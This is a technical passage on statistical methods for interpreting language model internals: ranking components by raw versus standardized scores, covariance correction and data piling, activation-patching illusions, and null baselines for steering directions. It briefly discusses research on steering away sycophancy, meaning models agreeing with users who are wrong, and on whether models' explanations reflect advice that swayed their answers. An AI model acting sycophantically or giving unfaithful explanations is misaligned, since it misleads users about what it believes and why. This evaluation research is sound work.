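Their s is the standard error of the difference, which equals the within-class standard deviation multiplied by √(2/n) when the sets are the same size. Since n is the same for every component in a ranking, the method also applies to Cohen's d if the constant is rescaled. At their strictest threshold, Tusher and colleagues estimated that 18% of the 46 selected genes were false positives, against 28% without the constant. Ranking by the raw ratio of activity gave 73–84% false positives, because most genes had low activity and their ratios often doubled by chance. An independent laboratory method contradicted the result for only one of 11 genes selected by SAM.

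Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, used all the genes to improve the estimate of each one's variance. His method, which is part of the software package limma, pulls the variance towards a typical value s₀²:

s̃² = (f₀s₀² + fs²) / (f₀ + f)

Here f is the degrees of freedom of the component's own variance estimate, which is 198 for two sets of 100 prompts. f₀ sets how much weight the typical variance, s₀², gets, and limma estimates both f₀ and s₀² from how much the variances differ between genes. If f₀ is zero, each gene keeps its own variance and the score is an ordinary t-statistic. If f₀ is infinite, every gene has the same denominator and the ranking is the same as for raw scores. Values in between give a compromise between standardized and raw scores.

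In an experiment on zebrafish with a defective gene, the array included two measurements of that gene and two of another gene it was known to control. Smyth's method ranked those four measurements at the top, but neither the raw difference nor the ordinary t-statistic did.

Suppose the typical standard deviation is 1 and f₀ is 4. Using the adjusted variances lowers head A's score from 5 to 0.14 and leaves head B's at 1.01. The typical variance gets only 2% of the weight, but 2% of it is still much larger than A's own variance. The result depends on f₀. If the heads' true spreads range over several orders of magnitude, limma will estimate a smaller f₀ and A will keep more of its original score.

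There is also a difference of purpose. SAM and limma correct for spreads that are too small by chance, which is likely with four samples per group. With 100 prompts per set, A's spread really is about 0.004, and there is little error for shrinkage to correct. What makes A a poor candidate is the size of its contribution, and a third method from genomics tests that directly. (The next section deals with shrinking a full covariance matrix, which affects the direction itself.)

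McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, pointed out that an arbitrarily small difference can be significant under ordinary tests, and even under limma's. They test whether the true difference exceeds a minimum τ that the researcher sets in advance. Suppose τ is 0.1, or 1% of the total difference between the prompt sets. Head A's contribution fails because it is below 0.1, even though it is 35 standard errors above zero. Head B's is 7.1 standard errors above zero and 6.7 above τ, so it passes.

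McCarthy and Smyth compared six ranking methods on simulated data, aiming to find genes whose activity changed by more than a factor of 1.5. They measured the probability that each method ranked such a gene above one that changed less. This probability was 0.997 for both their own test and the raw difference, and 0.953 for the ordinary t-statistic. On real microarrays the gap was larger, with 0.983 for their test, 0.982 for the raw difference and 0.785 for the ordinary t-statistic. Raw ratios did poorly in the SAM paper, but there Tusher and colleagues wanted to find genes that had changed at all, whereas McCarthy and Smyth counted only large changes as correct, which favours a raw score.

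Minimum-effect tests are still in use. *edgeR v4*, a 2025 paper on a software package for gene-sequencing data, describes one and warns against the common shortcut of applying separate cutoffs for significance and effect size. In sequencing data, that shortcut tends to favour genes with low activity, and the usual guarantee on the false positive rate may no longer hold.

### Choosing the constant

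Adding a constant to the standard deviation is the simplest of these remedies to apply to model components. In the two-head example, a constant of 0.1 gives A a score of 0.19 and B a score of 0.95.

| Constant added | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The order changes at a constant of about 0.016, so a researcher could put either head first by choosing the constant after seeing the scores. Tusher and colleagues avoided this with an automatic rule that groups genes by spread and chooses the constant that makes the scores about equally variable in every group. Another rule, which Smyth tested, uses the 90th percentile of all the spreads as the constant. Adding a constant that large gives nearly the same ranking as the raw difference. In his simulations, this rule worked about as well as limma when the genes'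 variances differed moderately, but worse than the ordinary t-statistic when they differed a great deal.

A researcher can also choose the constant s₀ in the denominator based on the smallest contribution that would matter. A component's score can never exceed its raw contribution divided by s₀, however small its spread. If contributions below 1% of the total, or 0.1 units here, should never score above 0.5, then s₀ has to be at least 0.2. This rule ties s₀ to the scale of the model, which helps because a constant of 0.1 could be substantial in one model and negligible in another. The adjusted score is no longer Cohen's d, so Cohen's thresholds do not apply to it.

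### When standardizing helps

Raw scores favour components with large outputs, even when their apparent contribution is noise. Suppose a third head has the same raw contribution as B, 2.0, but a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of its contribution is 2.8, so a difference of 2.0 could easily be chance. A raw ranking would still place this head level with B, although its low d of 0.1 would reveal the problem.

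Raw scores are also hard to compare across layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's top-ranked features had magnitudes of 2.0 at layer 12, 5.8 at layer 16, 11.9 at layer 20 and 29.1 at layer 24. A single list of raw scores from all four layers would mostly contain features from layer 24.

Smyth's simulations suggest that the better score depends on how much the components' true variances differ. When the variances were very different, the ordinary t-statistic had a 74.8% chance of ranking a truly changed gene above an unchanged one, compared with 68.8% for the raw difference. When the variances were nearly the same, the raw difference did better, at 77.1% compared with 75.0%. Attention heads probably resemble the first case, because their activation scales differ so much. But the simulations counted any truly changed gene as a correct result, however small the change, which also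 favours standardized scores.

A small contribution can have a large effect if later parts of the model amplify it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2-7B recognises a word that its tokenizer has split into two pieces. They paired splits that the model handled well with ones it handled badly, and measured success by how similar the split word's late-layer activation was to the unsplit word's. Three attention heads near the start of the model wrote vectors that pointed only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Copying those heads' outputs from a successful run into a failed one closed 39% of the gap between the two. The MLP layer that follows the heads combines their weak signal with the second piece of the word.

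Busigin and Pinter's result is good evidence against dismissing a head because its projection is small. It is weaker evidence for ranking by d, because they copied each head's whole output, most of which lay outside the direction they measured. They also did not report whether those heads would have stood out on a standardized score.

Amplification is harder to defend for head A. A later layer that reads the stream along the shared direction receives A's 0.02 units together with the combined variation of every other component, which in the example has a standard deviation of 5. The layer could isolate A's signal only along another direction that the rest of the model mostly doesn't use, and a projection onto the shared direction would not reveal that. Dividing each raw contribution by the stream's standard deviation shows how large it is relative to the stream's variation along the shared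 direction. This gives 0.004 for A and 0.4 for B. These scores have no units, keep the raw order and add up to the stream's d of 2.

### What to report together

No single score distinguishes a strong contribution from a consistent one, so a ranking should include at least four numbers for each highlighted component: the raw contribution, its share of the total, the within-class standard deviation, and d with a confidence interval. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* uses d to compare training methods and also reports the raw difference where size matters, because d describes "how cleanly two arms separate, not how much the difference matters". The share relies on raw contributions being additive. So do the scores in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which measure components along the direction that separates two possible answers.

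| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw contribution (95% interval) | 0.020 (0.019 to 0.021) | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) |
| Share of the total | 0.2% | 20% |
| Within-class standard deviation | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| Cohen's d (95% interval) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) |

The intervals in the table assume normally distributed projections, 100 held-out prompts per set and a fixed direction. The standard error of d is then approximately √(2/n + d²/(4n)). When the projections are far from normal, as they are for features that are usually zero, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this about 10,000 times, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the ends of the interval.

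For a difference-of-means direction, the researcher should resample only the held-out prompts, separately within each set. Resampling all the prompts before dividing them would put copies of the same prompt in both the fitting and scoring data and bring back the bias the division was meant to remove. If several prompts share a template, the researcher should resample whole templates, as Krishnamachari advises for related measurements in general. Resampling templates usually gives a wider interval.

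## Directions along which activations barely vary

Dividing by a small spread can distort the choice of direction as well as the ranking of components. The residual stream varies far less along some directions than others, so a method that maximizes Cohen's d will tend to pick a direction along which activations barely vary within each set of prompts.

### The largest attainable d

Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of the within-class covariance matrix Σ. These directions are perpendicular, the activations' components along them are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along vᵢ. Let δᵢ = vᵢ · r be the difference between the two class averages along vᵢ.

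Suppose the researcher divides each of these axes by its standard deviation, a step known as whitening. The spread is then 1 in every direction, so Cohen's d along a direction is simply the difference between the averages along it. This is largest along the rescaled difference vector itself, whose squared length is

d²(max) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / λᵢ

Each term is the squared d along one eigenvector, so a single direction with a tiny eigenvalue can contribute more than all the others together. In the original coordinates, the direction that reaches this maximum is Σ⁻¹r, which multiplies each δᵢ by 1/λᵢ. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses this covariance-corrected direction. The plain difference-of-means direction leaves each δᵢ as it is and has

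d²(plain) = (Σᵢ δᵢ²)² / Σᵢ λᵢδᵢ²

For example, suppose the means of the two sets differ by 10 along an eigenvector with a standard deviation of 5, and by 0.02 along another with a standard deviation of 0.004. The squared standardized differences sum to 4 + 25 = 29, so the largest possible d is 5.4. LDA reaches this value by giving the low-variance eigenvector about 3,100 times the weight of the other. The plain difference-of-means direction lies almost exactly along the high-variance eigenvector and has d = 2.0.

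Braun notes that the two directions, r and Σ⁻¹r, coincide when both sets have the same spherical covariance. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses one to study the other in a regime where they nearly coincide. In general, if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is κ times the smallest, their cosine similarity can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.57 for κ = 10 and 0.20 for κ = 100.

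### Why the correction amplifies noise

If the sets have no true difference, chance produces a squared difference of about 2λᵢ/n along eigenvector i. Dividing by λᵢ leaves 2/n, whatever the eigenvalue. Adding this up over all dimensions gives

d ≈ √(2 × dimension / n)

This assumes that the researcher knows the true covariance. In the running example, the whitened direction gives an effect size of 9.05 even if the activations have a participation ratio of 50, whereas the plain direction then gives only 1.0. The plain direction inflates the effect less because most of the chance difference falls along a few high-variance eigenvectors, where the spread is also large. Whitening removes this advantage by making the noise isotropic.

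The table below adds a real effect. It assumes that activations have a standard deviation of 5 along 50 eigenvectors and almost none along the rest. It also assumes that the sets' true means differ by 10 along one of those 50, so the true d is 2.

| Direction | No true difference, fitting prompts | True d of 2, fitting prompts | True d of 2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of means | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.79 |
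| Corrected with the true covariance | 9.05 | 9.27 | 0.43 |

The corrected direction does badly on new prompts because it gives full weight to 4,046 dimensions that contain only noise. It can still be better if the true difference lies along low-variance directions. With the two differences from the earlier example, it would separate new prompts by about 2.8, compared with at most 2.0 for the plain direction.

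### Data piling

Researchers have to estimate the covariance, usually from the same prompts, and 200 prompts give at most 198 nonzero eigenvalues. The sample has no within-class spread in the other 3,898 dimensions of the stream. Along any direction in those dimensions, the 100 prompts within each set all have the same projection, and d is infinite if the two sets' values differ.

Statisticians call this data piling. According to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017), Marron and colleagues first discussed it. *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination* (Ahn and Marron, 2010) showed that infinitely many directions produce piling and studied the one that puts the two piles furthest apart. That direction is the projection of r onto the dimensions without spread. In the running example, isotropic noise with standard deviation σ would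 produce piles about 8.8σ apart. On new prompts, the expected difference between the sets would be zero and the standard deviation would be σ. Chang, Ahn and Jung say in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification* (2021) that piling may indicate overfitting, since new data do not land on the same two points.

A direction with piling can still be useful. In *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, Ahn (2006) simulated 30 points from each of two classes in 4,000 dimensions, with class means that differed by 0.2 standard deviations in every coordinate, and the points piled up perfectly. These small differences add up to a true separation of 12.6 standard deviations, and the piling direction should separate new points by about 7.7. But the in-sample d would be infinite whether or not the classes differed, so it is not evidence of that separation.

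Software commonly avoids dividing by zero by using the pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction with no spread in the sample. This gives a finite d, which can hide the fact that the calculation has discarded 95% of the stream's dimensions. If rounding errors make some of the zero eigenvalues slightly positive, the code may invert them instead of ignoring them and return an enormous d.

Single heads are less affected because they have only 128 dimensions. With 100 prompts per set, a head's covariance is invertible but poorly estimated, so LDA would give a head with no signal a d of about 2.7, compared with 1.6 if the covariance were known. If the researcher fits on half the prompts, only 98 degrees of freedom remain, so every head shows piling.

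Marron, Todd and Ahn developed an alternative classifier, distance weighted discrimination, to overcome piling. Allmon, Marron and Hudgens (2020) describe the method in *diproperm* as minimizing the average inverse distance between the data points and the boundary. They use it in a permutation test for the kind of spurious separation that LDA can find between samples from identical distributions.

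### Regularization and the spectrum

The usual way to limit the correction is to add a constant α to every eigenvalue before inverting. The direction becomes (S + αI)⁻¹r, where S is the estimated covariance and I is the identity matrix. Shrinking S towards a multiple of the identity gives the same family of directions. Chang and colleagues show that α near zero gives the maximal data piling direction, while a very large α gives the plain difference of means. In between, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gets α/(λ + α) times the weight of a direction with no spread. Even a small α can have a large effect. In the two-eigenvector example, an α of 0.001, only 1/25,000 of the larger eigenvalue, lowers d from 5.4 to 2.2.

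Researchers can plot d against α for the fitting prompts and for held-out prompts. On the fitting prompts, d can only rise as α falls. If d on the held-out prompts falls at the same time, the correction is fitting noise. Researchers need to compute the final score on prompts that were not used to choose α.

The best α can be negative. Chang and colleagues analysed a model in which the classes differ in almost every coordinate and a few eigenvalues grow with the dimension. They proved that, as the dimension increases, one particular negative value of α makes new data pile up too, provided that the direction keeps only its components along the leading eigenvectors and the maximal data piling direction. In this idealized case, the low-variance directions contain a real difference between the classes that the plain direction uses poorly.

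Another check compares the direction with the eigenvalue spectrum. For a direction u of length one, the share of its energy on eigenvector vᵢ is (vᵢ · u)². If there is no true difference, this share is on average proportional to λᵢ for the plain direction and to 1/λᵢ for the corrected one. A corrected direction with most of its energy on the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues therefore looks much like noise. The spectrum should come from a large separate sample of similar prompts, because 200 prompts are too few to estimate the small eigenvalues.

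*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) makes a simple version of this comparison for nine tasks. A direction that separates true from false statements captures 0.5% to 29.3% of the variance, depending on the task, while the largest share along any perpendicular direction ranges from 8.5% to 42.6%. A random direction in a stream of width 4,096 would capture 0.02% on average, so even the truth direction with the smallest share probably has more variance than most directions. However, the shares appear to include the gap between true and false statements, so using only the variance within each class would be a stricter test.

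### Outlier coordinates

Very large variances cause the opposite problem. In many transformers, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest, typically at particular tokens such as the first. Researchers call these values massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 92–93% of the activation variance at layers 3 to 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In untrained copies of the model, the leading direction accounted for at most 5%.

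The participation ratio at those layers is about 1.2, so the noise formula predicts a d of only 0.15 with 100 prompts per set. But the outlier can also hide a real difference. Suppose the sets differ by 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 5, and one outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and no true difference. With 100 prompts per set, the outlier's two averages will typically differ by about 14 by chance, so the plain direction points mostly along the outlier. Its d is 0.2 on the fitting prompts and 0.07 on new ones, compared with 2 along the right direction. A component that writes only to the outlier coordinate would account for two-thirds of the total raw contribution, though its contribution is entirely noise.

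The covariance correction helps here because it divides the outlier's difference by a variance of 10,000. Researchers can more simply divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation, which requires only 4,096 variances and no correlations. Ahn cites a result by Bickel and Levina that, in some settings with few samples and many dimensions, ignoring correlations classifies better than estimating them. Researchers can also drop the outlier coordinates or read the stream after normalization. In Pythia-160M, the final normalization lowered the leading direction's share from 64% to 6%. These figures come from the text of 88 articles, and the last token of a short prompt may have milder outliers.

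### Whether low-variance directions matter to the model

The effect of a direction's natural variation on the output depends on the direction's standard deviation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that direction. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.004 can matter as much as one with a standard deviation of 5 if the output is 1,250 times as sensitive to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about SliceGPT, a method that compresses models by removing low-variance directions. SliceGPT accounts for the activation energy it discards but not for how much later layers would have amplified it.

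Recent experiments suggest that variance is a poor guide to importance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found a participation ratio of 1.4 at the final layer of GPT-2 small, which means that one or two directions hold most of the variance. Yet keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269. Pushing activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output by 0.12, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. In the Mistral model, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found a 4% overlap between the 128 highest-variance directions and the 128 that correlate best with a later layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a direction tied to the model's predictions lies at 84–86° to the main axes of variance. The angle is weaker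 evidence, because most random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular to each other.

The removal experiment shows that low-variance directions matter as a group. Removing hundreds at once can ruin a model's predictions even if each has little effect, so the experiment is only limited evidence that any one of them matters. The explanation in *Variance Is Not Importance* also has a gap. The paper defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity and reports that sensitivity is about equal across all 768 dimensions. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, but the paper concludes that it is spread broadly.

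### The dormant-direction illusion

Researchers often test a direction by activation patching, in which they run a model on one prompt and replace its activation's projection onto that direction with the projection from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed when the direction combines a "causally disconnected" direction with a "dormant" one. Activations differ between the prompts along the disconnected direction, but this has no effect on the output. The dormant direction could change the output, but activations barely vary along it from prompt to prompt.

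Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is 0 for every input. Patching from another input x′ along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x). The output becomes x′, as if the patch had replaced the third value, which the network normally uses.

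Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-2 small. In their prompts, two people go to a store, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model give the wrong name. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the layer's whole activation, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. The layer has 3,072 hidden dimensions but writes to a residual stream with 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

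In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the training method, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that a faithful representation will usually extend into dimensions that later weights ignore, because inputs cause variation there too. To show this, they applied the removal test to the third hidden value of the toy network. Only 20% of its effect remained, so the test would reject the correct direction.

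That 20% holds only if the remaining part of the direction is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line this part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length one, and then 100% of the effect remains. The same is true of the illusory direction, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the removal test works.

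Wu and colleagues' better objection to the GPT-2 result is that the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They therefore saw no sign that the layer encodes anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that because several components usually share a task, a shift of nearly half the preference is notable even when the answer stays the same. Neither argument explains why one direction should have a larger effect than the whole layer that contains it.

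Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain this in *Whose Effect Is It?* by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. For example, if two prompts' activations differ by (1, 0) and the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching both coordinates does nothing, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by ½ and patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −½.

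Training a direction for the largest possible effect favours parts like these. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of patching the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They do not claim to settle what counts as an illusion, and they note that a residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than patching the whole state (a reduction of 140.7%, compared with 123.6%).

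A difference-of-means direction is less likely to have this problem because it isn't trained to change the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching along it has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state if the activations for every pair of prompts differ along a single line and the class determines the answer. This result doesn't generally extend to the LDA direction, which tilts away from the difference of means towards directions with little variance, including any dormant ones.

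## Choosing a null baseline

A score such as d = 1.5 is hard to interpret until the researcher knows what scores the same procedure would give if there were nothing to find. Those scores are the null baseline. Researchers can build one in many ways, and a result that easily beats one baseline can fall short of another.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for testing so many voxels, it found some that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights, and an effect can be far too large to be chance and still appear in a network that has learned nothing. The paper therefore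 recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives. The researcher names something else that could have produced the result, builds a case in which the mechanism of interest is absent, and repeats the whole procedure. This is much easier with a neural network than with a brain, because randomizing weights or relabelling prompts takes little effort.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it can support |
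|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | The vector's length | Activation geometry, labels and fitting | The direction does more than a typical direction in the stream |
| Covariance-matched directions | The shape of the activations' variation | Labels and fitting | The direction does more than others with similar variance |
| Directions within the main principal components | The high-variance subspace | Labels, fitting and everything outside the subspace | The result isn't due only to lying in that subspace |
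| Shuffled labels | All activations and the fitting procedure | The link between prompts and labels | The two sets differ in some way |
| Sign flips within pairs | The same, plus the pairing | Which member of each pair is which | The members of the pairs differ consistently |
| Randomly initialized model | Architecture, prompts and labels | Everything learned in training | Training produced the result |
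| Positions where nothing is decided | The trained model and its components' general effects | The decision | The component matters more for this decision than elsewhere |
| Random component sets matched on size and layer | The number and location of the components | The ranking | The ranking picks better components than chance |

### Random directions

A researcher can draw an isotropic random direction by sampling each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution and scaling the vector to length one. In the running example, the cosine between such a vector and the difference-of-means direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Almost all random directions are therefore nearly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, which makes them an easy baseline to beat.

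Some published directions fail even this test. *CogBias* (2026) examines whether steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, can reduce cognitive biases. The learned direction did not have a significantly larger effect than 100 random directions of the same length in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. Where the gap was largest, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones lowered it by 0.087 on average. Most of the reduction probably came from disturbing the activations, regardless of direction.

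How a learned direction compares with random ones also depends on the intervention. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely steered a model when the steering strength was fixed. When the strength varied with the context, random directions and even single neurons were competitive with learned directions on six of 11 tasks. A fair baseline therefore needs the same tuning as the learned direction.

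Random directions have a more basic weakness as a baseline for separation scores, because they aren't fitted to the prompts as the difference-of-means direction is. If two sets of 100 prompts have no true difference, d along a random direction has a standard deviation of 0.14. With a participation ratio of 50, d along the fitted direction is still about 1.0, so it would beat thousands of random directions. The comparison is fair only on held-out prompts.

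Covariance-matched directions are drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. They are well suited to testing a difference-of-means direction because, if the sets have no true difference, r has covariance (2/n)Σ, so after scaling to length one, a covariance-matched direction has the same distribution as a direction fitted to noise. The two are interchangeable on held-out prompts but not on the fitting prompts, because the random direction is unrelated to the noise in those prompts and its d is again about 0.14, rather than the fitted direction's 1.0. The within-class covariance is the better choice, because the total covariance includes the gap between the sets and would tilt the random directions towards the real one.

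Directions drawn from the main principal components are confined to fewer dimensions, so they are often closer to the real direction. With eight components, the standard deviation of their cosine with the real direction can reach 1/√8, or about 0.35. Whether this baseline is stricter than an isotropic one depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, pushing along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output much less than pushing along random ones, so an isotropic baseline would be harder to beat there.

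### Relabelled prompts

Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure avoids the fitting problem, because each shuffled direction is also fitted to the prompts. For unpaired prompts, the shuffle reassigns the 200 labels at random, keeping 100 in each set. For matched pairs, it should swap labels only within pairs, which flips the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half. Shuffling across pairs brings back the noise that the two prompts in a pair share. If the noise in paired prompts has a correlation of 0.9 and the participation ratio is 50, the baseline d would be 1.0 instead of 0.3, and a real effect could go unnoticed.

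Neither kind of relabelling protects against confounds. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, shuffling removes the difference in length along with the difference in harmfulness, so a head that responds only to length will beat the baseline.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared sign flips with two kinds of random direction. It tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, in Qwen3-14B. The direction was the average difference between paired activations, which is the same as the difference of means for matched pairs. Adding it at layer 28 shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers by an average of 4.23 logits (the scores from which a model computes its probabilities) over 128 test items.

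Directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence. They drew 320 directions of each kind.

| Baseline | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
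|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign flips within pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The team had set a 1% significance level in advance. At that level, the real direction beat both kinds of random direction (p = 0.009 after correction) but not the sign-flipped ones (p = 0.016). The team had also required the weakest effects among the 128 items to beat each baseline, but these beat none of the three. The overall result was therefore negative, although the team did not know how sensitive this second test was.

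The four sign-flipped directions with larger effects had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real direction, so they were close to being copies of it. Luo and colleagues derived a diagnostic, A, that predicts how often this will happen:

1. Let gᵢ be the difference within pair i and u the real direction. A sign-flipped direction is the average of εᵢgᵢ, scaled to length one, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.
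2. Before scaling, its component along u is the average of εᵢ(gᵢ · u). The signs are independent, so this has mean zero and standard deviation rms(gᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs.
3. By the same reasoning, the length of the unscaled average is about rms(|gᵢ|)/√n.
4. The cosine is the component along u divided by the length. The factor √n cancels, which leaves

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(gᵢ · u) / rms(|gᵢ|)

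A² is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along the real direction. For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921, and A differed from it by 0.075 on average. The approximation gets worse when some pairs have much larger differences than others.

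Because n cancels, adding more pairs does not reduce the alignment, but a clearer effect increases it. In the earlier example with 50 high-variance eigenvectors and a true d of 2, A would be about 0.26 for 100 pairs with uncorrelated members. If the members of each pair have a correlation of 0.9, their shared noise cancels, each pair's difference is closer to the average difference, and A rises to 0.55. If every pair differs in exactly the same way, flipping signs can only produce the real direction or its opposite.

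The test is still valid despite this alignment because it relies on exchangeability. If there is no effect, swapping the members of a pair leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the real direction is equally likely to take any rank among the flipped ones, however similar the directions are.

Alignment limits what a researcher can conclude. In Luo and colleagues' data, directions with cosines near 0.30 to the real direction already had 73% of its effect on average, and those near 0.69 had 91%. Because near-copies of the real direction work almost as well, failing to beat the flipped directions is poor evidence that the real direction has nothing to do with sycophancy. Beating isotropic directions supports the claim that the real direction does more than nearly perpendicular ones, but not that it is the only direction with this effect, since a direction with a cosine of only 0.30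 would typically beat them too. The effect does depend on direction, because reversing the real one gave −3.90. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did not control the cosines experimentally.

The exchangeability assumption is doubtful for a different reason. In the prompts used to build the direction, the sycophantic answer always began with "Yes" and the non-sycophantic one with "No", so the members of a pair differ systematically even if the model has no representation of sycophancy.

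In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used balanced flips, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. A direction for continuing English text in French then beat all three baselines in Qwen3-14B and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a direction can pass the full test. Balanced flips cancel any difference that all pairs share, which should remove much of the retained alignment. But the real labelling gives every pair the same sign, so it can never occur among balanced flips, and the argument about equally likely ranks no longer applies exactly.

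Alignment matters less when a researcher scores separation instead of steering, provided they use the shuffled labels for both fitting and scoring. In the matched-pair example, a flipped direction with a cosine of 0.55 separates the correctly labelled sets with d = 1.1, but its own relabelled sets with d of about 0.3. A researcher who fits the direction with shuffled labels but scores it with the correct ones would therefore get a baseline several times too high.

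*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), a later steering study, appears at first to contradict *SteerCheck*. It tested 109 combinations of direction, layer and strength across four models and seven behaviours. On average, the real directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 in the intended direction, while label-shuffled directions shifted it by 0.001. Raj concluded that the effects are specific to the learned directions.

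Raj shuffled by flipping signs independently within pairs, as Luo and colleagues did in their main comparison. The two studies differ mainly in how they summarize the results. Raj averaged over 20 shuffled directions, and because every pattern of signs is as likely as its opposite, large effects in opposite directions cancel. Luo and colleagues counted individual directions that beat the real one. Raj's real directions exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their shuffled directions in only 72.5% of cases, and in 53% for Llama 3.1, compared with about 96% against isotropic directions. Raj also matched the shuffled directions to the real ones by length, and used KL divergence only for a separate set of random directions, which may explain some of the difference between the studies. Raj did not report the shuffled directions' cosines with the real ones. Both studies found that sign-flipped directions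 are much harder to beat than isotropic ones.

Label shuffling can also reveal a problem that covariance-matched directions miss. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer used its internal representation of an expert's advice. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer. This sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models.

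Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in Llama-3.2-3B to predict which answer the expert had named, then removed them from the activations. This had a small effect on the explanation, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's advice, but the effect was reliably larger than that of removing covariance-matched directions. Directions fitted with scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it, so most of the effect depended on the fitting procedure but not on correct labels.

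Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. The scrambled and real directions removed similar amounts, which made that comparison fair. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the real direction passed one test against both baselines. But even though all the directions had the same length, the real one changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled directions and 12 times as much as the covariance-matched ones.

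### Randomly initialized models

Relabelling keeps the model's trained weights. To test whether a result depends on what the model has learned, a researcher can instead replace those weights with random ones and keep the prompts and labels the same.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments of this kind, each with 100 randomized models. In the first, simple classifiers predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the same layer of randomized copies. In the second, classifiers predicted parts of speech, and they beat the ones trained on random networks only at BERT's middle layers.

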